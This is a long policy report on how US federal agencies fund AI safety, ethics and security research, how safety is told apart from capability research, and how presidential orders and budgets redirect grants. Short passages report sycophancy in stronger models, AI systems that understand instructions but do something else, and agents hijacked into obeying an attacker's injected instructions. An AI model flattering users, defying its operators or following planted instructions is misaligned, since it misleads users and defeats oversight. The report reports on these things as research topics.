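In the online summary of their paper, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, Ren and colleagues add that the correlations between safety scores and capability change over time. TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, was less closely tied to capability when models were weaker. They expect the same change with sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, which was worse in the more capable models they tested (a correlation of −0.67). A reader pointed out in the comments that a score can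 correlate perfectly with capability and still hardly rise, and that nobody would advertise a gain of half a point. A funder would want to know how much a score changes with capability as well as how strongly the two are correlated.

Later research supports a cautious reading. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models on four safety tests for AI agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The usual score combines the share of unsafe records the model identifies with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. That score had a correlation of 0.76 with a general knowledge test, but the share of harmless records that the same models correctly labeled safe had a correlation of only 0.16. Labeling every record unsafe would give a usual score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid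 results.

Wang and colleagues also caught their own mistake of relying on too few models, which others could easily make. With seven models, those better at recognising harmless records seemed worse at refusing harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they picked seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

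Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar knowledge scores had different safety scores, and the differences seemed to depend on which company had made them. This is more encouraging for people who want to fund safety separately, because it suggests that safety doesn't simply follow from capability. The researchers describe their work as exploratory, and they measured capability with only two tests of knowledge. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, similarly found that training aimed specifically at safety reduced agents' vulnerability by more than general improvement would predict.

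### Cases that resist sorting

Interpretability research is the hardest to measure. Ren and colleagues left it out because it had no well-established tests, and so no scores to correlate. Engineers can use an understanding of how a model works for any purpose. One sentence of NSF's safety call asked both for ways to inspect a model's internal logic and for ways of "improving the performance" by adapting that logic. A researcher who found the part of a model that handles arithmetic could use the discovery to check the model's sums or to make it better at them. A funder can only ask how the team plans to use its findings, which means relying again on stated purpose, with its weaknesses.

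Whether robustness work counts as safety or capability research depends partly on whether the test is fixed or an attacker responds to each new model. ANLI is a fixed set of questions that fooled the best models of its day but not the stronger models that followed. Similarly, accuracy on a collection of photographs chosen to be hard for image-recognition systems had a 0.98 correlation with ordinary accuracy. But among image-recognition models trained to resist attack, those with better ordinary accuracy tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.42) when an attacker could calculate the most damaging small changes to a picture. GARD's software, which lets researchers run many attacks on a defence, is therefore closer to safety research than a fixed set of hard examples is. A project's classification can also change over time. A grant to improve results on ANLI would have looked like security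 research when the test was new, but a few years later a bigger model would have achieved the same improvement.

Work on instruction following looks like capability research on the figures, but people who worry about advanced AI are less concerned that a system will misunderstand an instruction than that it will understand and do something else. Ordinary chatbot tests can't show whether this will happen, because models rarely have a reason to disobey when asked to summarise an article. Ren and colleagues partly agree, saying that if such cases will persist in more capable models, current tests fail to capture them. A safety funder should want better tests of this problem and be wary of paying for higher scores on existing ones.

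Following instructions can also make an AI agent unsafe. The agents that CAISI hijacked were following an attacker's instructions. A project that taught agents whose instructions to ignore would be security research, though researchers might describe it in almost the same words as a project to make agents better at following instructions.

AI for cyber defence is also hard to classify, because it protects ordinary software rather than AI. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that ended in August 2025, teams built AI systems that find and repair flaws in widely used software without human help. The stated purpose was security, and safe software libraries are a public good, but the measured effect was to make AI better at a difficult programming task.

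Attackers also start by finding flaws. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models almost always knew more about cyberattacks. The correlation between capability and safety was −0.86, with less knowledge of cyberattacks scored as safer. Repairing a flaw mainly helps the defender, so a competition that rewards repairs is less worrying than one that rewards only discovery. Hendrycks and Mazeika might still count the work as safety research, because their definition includes reducing the harm that people can do with AI across society. Under the narrower definitions that most agencies use, it is capability research with a protective aim. Including its funding in the total for AI safety would overstate how much researchers are doing to keep AI itself under control.

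AI Forge is similarly ambiguous. Its three research areas all sound like safety and security. Yet Erwin Gianchandani, the assistant director who runs NSF's technology and partnerships directorate, said in NSF's announcement that the programme "will propel advancements in AI capabilities". He may have meant only that the military will be able to do more with AI it can trust. But commanders will use a system more often, and for riskier jobs, if they trust it, and an official who sees the programme that way might well prefer projects that speed up military use of AI.

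### Whether the line is worth drawing

Some researchers doubt that safety research can be separated from capability research at all. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety tests and argue that safety depends on who uses a system and how, as well as on the system. They note that GPT-5 is far more capable than GPT-2, an early language model, but could be judged less safe, because GPT-2 cannot help anyone design a weapon. A chatbot that explains chemistry well can be a good tutor or a danger, and which it will be cannot be determined from a score for the model alone. They also found that 81% of the tests covered only risks that researchers already knew about, so the tests would miss most unforeseen risks even if they could be perfectly separated from capability.

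Others think separating safety from capability research does harm. If improving cars' vision is the quickest way to stop them hitting people, a rule against funding that work seems perverse. A strict rule could also turn engineers who want reliable products against safety research. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves advise against a "safety vs. capabilities" framing and want safety and capabilities researchers to work together, as security specialists do with other software engineers.

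People who favor a stricter distinction worry that if capability work can pass as safety research, the researchers best placed to win safety grants will be those already doing what companies want, and there are more of them. NSF has used "trustworthy AI" to describe its whole AI budget request, which shows how broadly a label can be applied when nothing limits it. There is little evidence that safety funding has shifted toward capability work, though. Ren and colleagues examined tests rather than grants, and they had their own view of which research deserved support.

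The car example is less troubling because carmakers already pay for better vision systems, which help sell cars, but have less reason to pay for general methods of proving systems safe. A federal agency with $10 million a year for safety gets more for it by funding what companies neglect, even if the companies' own research also prevents accidents. That is a better reason for NSF's rule than any claim that capability research is bad, and it makes the exact line between safety and capability research less important. A project near that line is a good use of safety money only if nobody else would do it.

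Agencies could ask for more evidence even though safety and capability research overlap. Applicants could report how their method affects results on both an ordinary performance test and a safety test, and grantees could report this again when the grant ends. Most technical teams already run both kinds of test. This would help less with interpretability, and with the robots and power grids that made up most of NSF's safety programme, because those fields seldom have dozens of comparable systems with published scores. It wouldn't help with the fairness audit, because the audit doesn't change the bank's system until someone acts on the findings.

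## How much is spent

Agencies report their total spending on AI research to Congress without separating out ELSI, safety or security research, so outsiders have to estimate those amounts. For NSF alone, estimates can range from about 0.5% to 15% of its AI spending, depending on which research is counted.

### What agencies report

The High-Performance Computing Act of 1991 launched the programme now called Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD), which must report to Congress every year. Agencies now sort their computing research into 12 program component areas, including robotics, cybersecurity and large-scale data. NITRD added an area for AI in time for the 2020 budget request, after the president ordered agencies to account for their AI spending in a standard way.

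An agency puts each programme in the area that matches its main emphasis. If the main emphasis is AI, the money counts as core AI spending. If it is another area, such as robots, all the money counts under that area, and the agency separately reports how much of it supports AI. Research on how someone could exploit flaws in an AI system's goals belongs in the AI area, but most cybersecurity research does not.

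The latest figures are from the National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026), published in May. The table combines both kinds of AI spending, in millions of dollars.

| Agency | 2024 (actual) | 2025 (estimated) | 2026 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 1,270 | 1,265 | 748 |
| NSF | 825 | 890 | 517 |
| Energy Department | 468 | 646 | 531 |
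| Defense Department, except DARPA | 483 | 531 | 394 |
| DARPA | 322 | 324 | 242 |
| Agriculture Department | 109 | 111 | 99 |
| NIST | 52 | 56 | 54 |
| Others | 382 | 369 | 238 |
| Total | 3,911 | 4,191 | 2,823 |

The 2026 column shows what the president requested in 2025. Actual spending is probably higher, because Congress gave all five agencies covered in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* more than he requested.

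Even the figures for past years are less exact than they look. NIH is the largest funder in the table mainly because of AI work inside its other computing programmes. It reports 40% of its spending on large-scale data as AI in each of the three years, and 38% of its spending on how people interact with computers. These shares barely change even when the budgets do, which suggests that NIH applies a fixed percentage instead of counting projects. NIH accounts for more than half of the AI money reported outside the AI area in 2025.

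Estimates of the total for a single year can also differ greatly. NITRD earlier put AI spending for 2024 at about $3.0 billion, some $900 million less than the figure the council published in 2026. Part of the gap may come from what each count includes, since the earlier total is meant to cover only non-defence research, although it includes several defence offices. The gap is many times the combined cost of all the NSF safety and ethics programmes.

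The budget tables do not include intelligence spending. IARPA takes part in NITRD but has no row in the tables, so the cost of TrojAI is not counted.

### Why there is no line for ethics or safety

Program component areas are mostly types of technology, while ELSI, safety and security research is defined by its purpose. A study of safe robots can go under robotics, and one on proving that an autonomous vehicle will behave as intended can go under networked physical systems, which includes "assured autonomy". To total safety spending, an official would have to look through most of the 12 areas.

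The definition of the AI area has changed too. The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) included the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI, as well as safety and security. The 2026 version drops research on ethical, legal and societal implications but keeps the security and resilience of AI systems, under which it lists interpretability and making systems controllable. Agencies could still report a study of AI and tenants' rights as AI research, but the definition no longer mentions such work.

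In 2024 the council listed agencies' programmes under each strategy of the national plan, with 24 entries for ELSI research and 17 for safety and security, but did not say how much each received. Even with sums, the lists would have been hard to use. TRAILS, the institute for AI in law and society, appears twice under ELSI and again under partnerships, and ReDDDoT, NSF's responsible design programme, appears under both ELSI and fundamental research. The ELSI entries also include policy work, such as the patent office's guidance on inventions made with AI. The safety entries include an advisory committee on biotechnology and a DARPA project to make autonomous machines learn new conditions within a day, but omit Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, the one NSF programme devoted to AI safety.

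### Ways to estimate the missing figure

The simplest way to estimate spending is to add up the budgets of programmes with safety or ethics in their names. Anyone can check the total against published announcements. However, this method misses ordinary grants, such as the University of Massachusetts project on human preferences, and overcounts when a programme covers several technologies.

Another method is to classify individual awards using their public summaries. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* did this for NSF's computing directorate, which funds most of the agency's AI research. The federation, a think tank, searched for terms such as "machine learning" and found about 1,000 awards a year from 2018 to 2022, many of which were not about AI. It picked 100 at random from each year, read their titles and summaries, and classified each by its main purpose.

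The federation estimated that 10% to 15% of the directorate's AI money went to what it called trustworthy AI. Robustness and safety, which it counted together, received about 6%, while interpretability and fairness received about 2% each. Privacy made up the rest and grew quickly. Including awards for which trustworthy AI was a secondary aim raised the average to about 18%. The federation found no clear trend in the overall share.

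The sample was too small to show a trend. If half the awards drawn each year were about AI, a share of 12.5% would have a standard error of about 4.7 percentage points, so a move from 10% to 15% could easily be chance. The estimate for all five years combined is more reliable, with a standard error of about 2 points. Differences in the size of awards make the true errors larger. The growth in privacy research, from less than 1% to about 6%, might be due to a few awards.

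Judging which awards to count adds errors that a bigger sample would not remove. The federation classed both resistance to attack and reliability in unfamiliar conditions as robustness, and some of that work would count as capability research by Ren and colleagues' measurements. But it also missed nearly all research by lawyers and sociologists, because it looked only at computing awards and, among the social questions, only at fairness. It warned that its figures were neither exact nor conclusive.

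The federation also estimated that NSF's named programmes on trustworthy AI received around $20 million a year, or 2.5% of the nearly $800 million for AI. If both of its figures are about right, named programmes account for only about a fifth of the relevant money, so the estimate depends heavily on the method.

Software can sort far more awards than people can, by searching for keywords or by having a language model read each summary. But when the thing sought is rare, a small rate of false alarms distorts the answer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 AI awards are truly about safety. A program that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 45 real ones and about 48 false ones, so safety research will seem almost twice as common as it is. Researchers can correct for this if they have checked the program against a sample sorted by hand:

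true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05, which is correct. The correction is only as accurate as the hand-sorted sample, and people disagree about what belongs in it.

Extending the method beyond NSF is difficult because agencies publish different amounts of information about their awards. CSET's *Spurring Science*, a study of federal AI grants by a Georgetown University research centre, used a commercial database that gathers grant records from public sites. The study describes this variation as a key limitation, however the data are collected. Contracts and research by government staff are even harder to find in a grants database.

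Counting papers avoids some of these problems. Researchers usually acknowledge their funders in print, so one can count the papers on AI safety that list a federal agency. This includes work done under general grants, and work funded by DARPA as well as NSF. However, a paper proving a theorem may take a few months of a student's time, while one reporting tests on a real vehicle may cost a million dollars, and a single paper may list five funders. Papers also come out years after the funding is awarded. The method is better for seeing which agencies support a field than for estimating how much they spend on it.

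### One estimate, step by step

NSF's first round of safety grants provides a simple example. NSF announced $10.9 million for it in October 2023, and NSF now says that it invests over $700 million a year in AI:

10.9 / 700 = 0.016, or about 1.6%

A 5% set-aside like the genome project's would have provided $35 million from the same budget, enough for about 35 projects of the same average size instead of 11.

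The 1.6% includes private money. If Open Philanthropy's gift covered a quarter of this round, in line with its share of the planned budget, NSF's own part was about $8.2 million, or 1.2%. Spreading the grants over the three years that most of them last would lower the 1.6% to about 0.5% a year, but that comparison is fair only if the $700 million is spread out in the same way.

Adding other programmes raises the estimate. Around 2024, NSF had about $9 million left for the second safety round and awarded $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared service for studying large models. The AI-related part of ReDDDoT's first competition, a little over half, was worth about $10 million, and a fifth of the grant to TRAILS adds $4 million. The total is about $32 million. NSF put its AI spending for 2024 at $636 million, so the share is about 5%, the same as the genome project's.

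That count is generous, and the year was unusually good. The count includes private money, NIST's contribution to TRAILS, and several years of the inference service. However, it leaves out all the ordinary grants and the security programme. NSF has since closed two of the four programmes.

The percentage also depends on which total is used. The council's figure for NSF in 2024 is $825 million, which would reduce the 5% to just under 4%. For the 2026 request, the council's figure is lower than NSF's, at $517 million compared with $655 million.

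| What counts as ELSI or safety research at NSF | Amount | Share of AI spending |
|---|---|---|
| First safety round, spread over three years | $3.6 million | 0.5% |
| First safety round, without private money | $8.2 million | 1.2% |
| First safety round, as announced | $10.9 million | 1.6% |
| Four safety and ethics programmes around 2024 | $32 million | 5% |
| All "trustworthy AI" awards, at the federation's rate | $70–105 million | 10–15% |

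The last row is the roughest because it applies a 2018–2022 rate for the computing directorate to the whole agency today. The low figures are best for judging how much NSF deliberately set aside for safety, while the high ones are closer to what researchers spend on the subject under a broad definition.

### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research, is funded on a larger scale. In March 2026 the department offered $293 million for teams working on more than 20 national challenges, including nuclear energy, biotechnology and quantum computing. First-phase awards were to be worth $500,000 to $750,000, and second-phase awards $6 million to $15 million over three years (Liu 2026, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*).

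The Department of Energy has since spent more than it first offered. UA.News' *US Department of Energy announces 12 AI grants worth $159 million*, relying on a report in *Science News*, puts the first-year total at $434 million for 297 grants. The 12 second-phase projects average about $13 million each, more than the whole first round of NSF's safety programme. One team will build an AI platform to design and control particle accelerators, and another will use AI to speed up calculations about the particles inside protons.

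The $434 million is about 22 times what NSF planned to spend on its safety programme over two years. The comparison is slightly unfair because some Genesis teams will have to make their AI reliable enough to run expensive machines. But the goal of Genesis is faster science, and the total shows how much money an administration can direct to one kind of AI research.

### Other governments and private money

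Britain and Canada have smaller economies but separate budgets for AI safety. The British institute's budget is about eight times that of the American CAISI, although the American economy is roughly eight times the size of Britain's. The British institute also runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside research on keeping AI systems under control and aligned with people's intentions. The fund began in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to about £27 million (roughly $36 million) by early 2026. That is more than NSF's safety programme had, and close to the $40 million the Defense Department lists for AI Forge.

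In 2024, Canada promised its AI safety institute C$50 million over five years. That is about US$7 million a year, close to CAISI's budget, though Canada has only about an eighth of the American population. These totals can't simply be added up, because the Canadian institute is a partner in the Alignment Project, as are several charities and companies, including OpenAI, which gave the project $7.5 million.

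Comparing only institutes makes the United States look worse than comparing all public funding would, because NSF and DARPA pay for much of US safety research. Nobody has added up what the two agencies spend on that research. A complete comparison would also have to include Britain's research councils.

American foundations can outspend the federal programmes devoted to safety. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months, twice the planned cost of the two-year NSF programme it had helped fund.

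The companies that build the most advanced models probably spend far more than the federal government, but they don't publish comparable figures. A company with 100 safety researchers, each costing $1 million a year in pay and computing, would spend $100 million a year. Some of that work would also make its products more attractive, so outsiders would again have to decide what counts as safety research, with less information than they have about federal grants. Companies' pledges are not a reliable guide to their spending either. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on controlling superhuman AI, then disbanded the team less than a year later.

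### Whether to fix a share

In 2023 prominent AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The Federation of American Scientists called for NSF to expand its programmes on trustworthy AI until they were "a significant fraction" of its AI budget, but did not name a percentage.

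The main argument for a fixed share is that it would protect safety research from open competition and yearly budget disputes, as the genome set-aside protected ELSI research. Steady funding also persuades people to enter a field. A student who started a doctorate in 2023 because of NSF's safety programme would probably have graduated after the programme closed.

Some objections are about the number. No evidence shows that 5%, or a third, is the right amount, and the need for safety research does not obviously depend on the size of the budget. If Congress halved funding for AI research, a fixed share would halve the money for safety too, even though companies would keep releasing new systems.

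A government-wide share would also divide the money oddly among agencies. A 5% share of the council's 2025 total would be about $210 million. NIH would owe the most, about $63 million, because it reports so much medical data analysis as AI. NSF would owe about $45 million and DARPA only $16 million. NIH has good reason to study how AI affects patients, but it has few of the people who know how to test whether an AI agent will obey its operator.

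There may also be too few good proposals. NSF had planned to fund about nine safety projects a year, and the first round funded 11. This suggests that it could have spent a little more, but not that it could have spent three times as much. An exception like the one in the genome law would be sensible, though an agency that disliked the rule could use the exception to avoid it.

The most serious objection to requiring agencies to spend a fixed share of their AI funding on safety is that they can meet the requirement by relabelling projects. An agency that must spend 5% on safety can fund the same projects as before, but describe more of them as safety research and classify fewer as AI. Reported safety spending might then rise with hardly any new research.

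Congress could require agencies to report their spending on ELSI, safety and security research separately before requiring them to spend a set share on it. Agencies already report the National AI Research Institutes separately because the 2020 law required them to, and the council publishes a separate table for wireless research, which is part of a larger area. A similar table for this research would cost little and let Congress see whether spending was too low. Agencies would have to record the main purpose of each award, and lesser purposes where they mattered, as the federation did with its sample. Some agencies would still label awards generously, but outsiders could check each label if the agencies also published the list of awards.

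## How presidents and Congress redirect the money

No law reserves a share of federal AI money for safety or ethics research, so a new administration can change what agencies fund without asking Congress. The president can issue orders, tell agencies what to put in their budget proposals, and have them end grants they have already awarded. Congress sets total funding and can attach conditions. Since January 2025 the White House has used these powers to steer agencies away from research on bias and misinformation and towards AI security and the use of AI in science.

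### Executive orders

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. The president cannot use one to override a law or to spend money that Congress has not provided, so its effect on research depends on what agencies already have the power and money to do.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, on 30 October 2023. He told NSF to set up at least four more AI research institutes, start the pilot of the National AI Research Resource and fund a network of privacy researchers. He directed NIST to write guidance on testing advanced models, and other agencies to look for discrimination by AI systems in housing, public benefits and criminal justice. NSF had to pay for its part out of its existing budget.

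President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he made American dominance in AI the government's policy and called for systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He told officials to find and undo anything agencies had done under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy, and to write an action plan within 180 days.

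The revocation did not itself end any grants. NSF had made its awards under its own founding law, so the institutes and the computing pilot continued, and the AI Safety Institute survived under a new name. The revocation affected new work more. In 2024, an NSF officer could cite a presidential order to support funding a study of AI and housing discrimination, but a year later the officer's superiors could cite another order as a reason to refuse.

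### The AI Action Plan

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan says developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes the model hard to predict and therefore risky to use in defence, where lives may depend on it. It proposes the DARPA programme that became AI Forge, priority for interpretability, control and robustness in the next strategic plan, and a hackathon where university researchers would look for weaknesses in AI systems. It also calls for agencies to share methods for evaluating AI.

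Most safety researchers would consider these subjects part of their field, although the administration had just removed the word "safety" from the institute's name. The administration supports them because a commander cannot rely on a system that nobody can predict. That reason applies to much technical safety research but almost no ELSI research.

Also on 23 July, Trump signed an order against "woke AI" that told agencies to buy only truthful, politically neutral language models. So the administration still cares about biased AI, but its concern is slanted answers rather than unequal treatment of racial groups. Researchers test chatbots for both in much the same way. They write pairs of questions that differ in one respect, compare the answers, and decide what a fair answer would look like. Fairness researchers had spent years on that last step, which is the hardest.

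### The yearly priorities memo

The heads of the White House's budget and science offices sign the yearly memo on research priorities. Agencies then send their budget proposals to the budget office, which can reject them, so agency officials have good reason to follow the memo.

In their September 2025 memo, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*, Vought and Kratsios (2025) listed the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability" of AI systems among their areas of emphasis for basic AI research, along with security and robustness against attack. New designs for AI systems and more efficient techniques, both capability research, came first on the list. Vought and Kratsios also asked for better ways to measure how reliable and accurate AI is, and complained that "woke ideology" had weighed down earlier federal research funding.

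Ten months later, Kratsios and Vought (2026) set the priorities for 2028 in *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*. They gave AI far more space, but did not mention interpretability, adversarial robustness or AI's ethical and social effects. Most of what they wrote about AI concerns the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's effort to apply AI to science. They told agencies to make it a central priority by funding AI models for particular sciences, the data to train them and automated laboratories.

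The omission may matter less than it seems, because Kratsios and Vought also told agencies to avoid crowding fields where private money is abundant and to favour work that companies are unlikely to do. Public funding of safety research is usually justified on those grounds, so an NSF official could still support it. But the official now has to argue that safety research fits the description, whereas a year earlier the field was named on the list.

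Kratsios and Vought suggested that agencies try "golden tickets", which let one reviewer recommend an unusual proposal that a panel would probably reject. This could help neglected subjects. A study that combines law and computer science might benefit, because specialists in each field tend to dislike part of it.

Their preference for projects that bring in outside money would help some subjects more than others. Safety research can attract wealthy donors, as Open Philanthropy's gift to NSF showed. A study of how automated screening affects tenants has few possible funders, and the companies that sell the software would have a conflict of interest.

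### The national security science strategy

Congress used the CHIPS and Science Act to require a science strategy for national security, and the White House published the *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* in August 2026. The White House named 12 fields within AI and autonomy, including "interpretability and control" and "adversarial robustness and AI security". It asked agencies to keep a dedicated focus on the listed technologies in their research.

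| Subject | Priorities for 2027 (September 2025) | Priorities for 2028 (July 2026) | Security strategy (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and control | Listed | Absent | Listed |
| Robustness and security of AI | Listed | Absent | Listed |
| Testing and measuring AI | Listed | Absent | Not among the AI fields |
| Ethical, legal and social effects of AI | Absent | Absent | Absent |
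| Main purpose of AI research | US leadership in AI | Faster scientific discovery | Military advantage and homeland defence |

The White House describes the strategy as consistent with the priorities for 2028, so the administration does not seem to have dropped interpretability and robustness. It has placed them under national security, which favours DARPA and the intelligence agencies over NSF's open competitions. This suits researchers who study attacks on drones, but not those who study failures in hospital software or cannot meet the citizenship rules that often come with defence money.

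The drafters also wrote that artificial general intelligence, or getting close to it, "could present fundamentally new opportunities and threats". In response, they called for the United States to lead in the technology and ruled out halting progress. They praised mutual restraint between rival countries on biological and chemical weapons and on weapons of mass destruction in space, but did not propose it for AI.

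The White House also wants to work with Congress to move research money to urgent needs "within budget cycles", meaning after Congress has approved it. This could speed up safety research after a serious accident, but it could also take money from a slower-moving subject partway through the year.

### Budget requests and appropriations

The president's yearly budget request is only a proposal. For fiscal year 2026, Trump requested about $3.9 billion for NSF, which had been receiving about $9 billion. In January 2026, Congress gave it about $8.75 billion. In April, he again proposed cutting the agency by more than half, for 2027. The agency-wide investments that NSF listed in that request include AI and the Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace programme, which funds work on attacks against machine learning, but AI safety and AI ethics have no separate headings.

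Congress has not enacted a full-year budget for 2027. The House committee's proposed 20% cut would leave NSF with about $7 billion, while the Senate draft, as McKenzie reported, would give it slightly more than it has now. A stopgap law funds the agency until 11 December. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) identifies it as the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act. The House passed it by 370 votes to 48.

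Appropriators who want to protect NSF have to fund it from a fixed sum that also covers the other agencies in the same bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* divides about $81 billion among the Commerce Department, the Justice Department, NASA, NSF and several smaller bodies. The committee notes that preparations for the 2030 census need substantial extra money. A larger grant budget for NSF may therefore mean less for the census or for law enforcement.

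Joel Widder, who has spent much of his career advocating for NSF, concludes in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (2026) that the agency's standing in the executive branch collapsed over twenty years while the appropriations committees kept defending it. He also blames Congress for giving NSF new duties by law without the money to carry them out. The CHIPS and Science Act's grants for research on social effects fit that description, since they have no minimum funding.

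The committees' support protects NSF's total budget more than any subject within it. Even if Congress gave NSF all the money it wanted, the agency could spend none of it on fairness in AI. Appropriators could change this by specifying an amount for safety or ethics research in the bill, as they did for trade enforcement in the Senate draft.

The president can also try to cancel money that Congress has already approved. He may withhold the money while Congress considers his request to rescind it. If he makes the request just before the funding expires, the money lapses before Congress has time to answer. This is called a pocket rescission. According to *The Topline* (2026), the law firm Steptoe's newsletter on appropriations, Trump tried this in late September with $810 million, most of it for refugees.

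The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, says the law does not allow a president to withhold money until it expires, a tactic called a pocket rescission. The administration disagrees. In 2025 the Supreme Court let a $4.9 billion pocket rescission go ahead while the lawsuit over it continued, but did not decide whether the practice is legal. NSF usually has two years to commit its main research money, and committing it early leaves less for a president to cancel. NSF's rush to commit its 2026 money before the fiscal year ended had this advantage, whether or not NSF intended it.

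### Ending grants already awarded

On 18 April 2025 NSF announced that its awards must not favour some groups at the expense of others, and that it would no longer support research on combating misinformation if that research could be used to infringe Americans' right to free speech. It began cancelling grants that did not fit, and had cancelled more than 1,700 by the end of the spring. These grants were originally worth well over $1 billion, though NSF had already paid out some of that money.

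NSF did not sort the cancelled grants by subject, so there is no official count of those on AI bias or misinformation. The largest group was in science education, especially projects to bring under-represented people into science, and a much smaller group was on misinformation. Grants on AI bias are hard to count because the words "AI" and "fairness" may appear in the summaries of both a project to teach machine learning to girls and one to measure errors in face recognition.

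Government-wide grant rules allow an agency to end an award that no longer serves "program goals or agency priorities", and NSF relied on that provision to end grants. Many researchers received a standard letter that gave no reason specific to their project and told them they could not appeal. Researchers objected that their projects had served NSF's priorities when it chose them, and that reviewers had already judged them worth funding. They also pointed out that Congress had directed NSF to broaden participation in science.

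Ending a grant midway can also waste money the government has already spent. For example, a team might spend two years collecting records of how a hiring system treats applicants, then lose its grant before analysing them. The public would have paid for most of a study without getting its findings.

Researchers and states sued, with mixed results. In June 2025 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ordered NSF and two other agencies to restore grants to researchers at the University of California while the case continued. She found that the form letters ending the grants were probably unlawful, and that cutting off funding for research because it promoted diversity probably violated the First Amendment. In August an appeals court refused to suspend her order.

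Other judges were less willing to step in. On 1 August Judge John Cronan in New York refused a request by 16 states to restore NSF grants to their universities. On 21 August the Supreme Court ruled five to four, in a case about NIH, that challenges to cancelled grants probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears disputes over government contracts. In September Judge Jia Cobb in Washington refused a request by scientific and educational organisations to restore NSF grants, largely for the same reason.

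The Court of Federal Claims can award money but generally cannot order an agency to revive a project. The contract is usually between the agency and a university, so a researcher whose university prefers not to sue may have no case there. These early rulings were not final judgments. For a time, a scientist in Berkeley could get a grant back while a colleague in New York with a similar termination letter could not.

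### Who decides which grants to make or end

The president's budget office has since drafted a revision of the government-wide grant rules that would give political appointees more power to award and cancel grants. *Averting a Shutdown, Congress Punts Federal Spending Decisions to December* (Lieberman, 2026) reports that the draft received nearly half a million public comments. Congress used the stopgap law to bar the office from completing the revision before 11 December. Steptoe reports that appropriators of both parties oppose the revision.

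In September officials were also drafting an executive order to create a board of appointees with a direct role in NIH's grant decisions. The White House dropped the order within days, after leading appropriators objected that it would undermine the peer review that Congress requires (Steptoe). Susan Collins and Patty Murray, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, are discussing how to word the yearly bill that funds NIH so that it protects the agency's merit-based grant-making.

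As Lieberman notes, the stopgap does not prevent agencies from changing their own rules, so NSF can go ahead with its July proposal to let senior leaders review funding recommendations and to end awards when priorities change. Protections written for NIH would not cover NSF either. The advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation warns in *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* that without stronger limits the administration will be able to keep delaying and redirecting research money.

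### "Super intelligence" and the new task force

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in their letters, websites and reports. He had argued the week before that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. For now, the new term covers the same technologies that the law calls artificial intelligence, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The order does not require agencies to change existing grants, contracts or regulations.

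The order assigns no new research and provides no new money. When the Pentagon renamed its AI office in November, it said that existing programmes and calls for proposals would continue, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Anyone tracing spending will have to search award summaries for both "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence", because new awards will increasingly use only the second term and older ones use only the first.

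A later step, redefining AI in law, could matter more. Trump gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition that reflects the abilities of today's most advanced systems, along with any changes to existing laws. The current definition is broad enough to include a simple program that scores people on parole. If Congress limited the definition to frontier models, some laws directing agencies to study AI might no longer cover such programs, even though courts and welfare offices use them far more than they use anything resembling superintelligence.

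On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It will coordinate the government's approach and review how agencies learn of AI-related hacks and failures. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role within 120 days, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). The deadline would be about 1 February 2027.

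The Force will not be a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026), and no one has given it a research budget. Trump did not say in his announcement what authority it would have (El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*). The Force's report could still recommend research on AI incidents, but agencies would first need consistent records of them. A related Justice Department group deals with law enforcement, and none of its six stated tasks is research (National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)).

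### Was the change justified?

The administration argues that voters choose a president partly to set priorities, and that Biden also used his office to favour the research he wanted. Its supporters add that much of the work on bias was political. Fairness has several conflicting mathematical definitions, as the National Science and Technology Council acknowledged in 2023, so they argue that a researcher who declares a system unfair has usually chosen one set of values over another.

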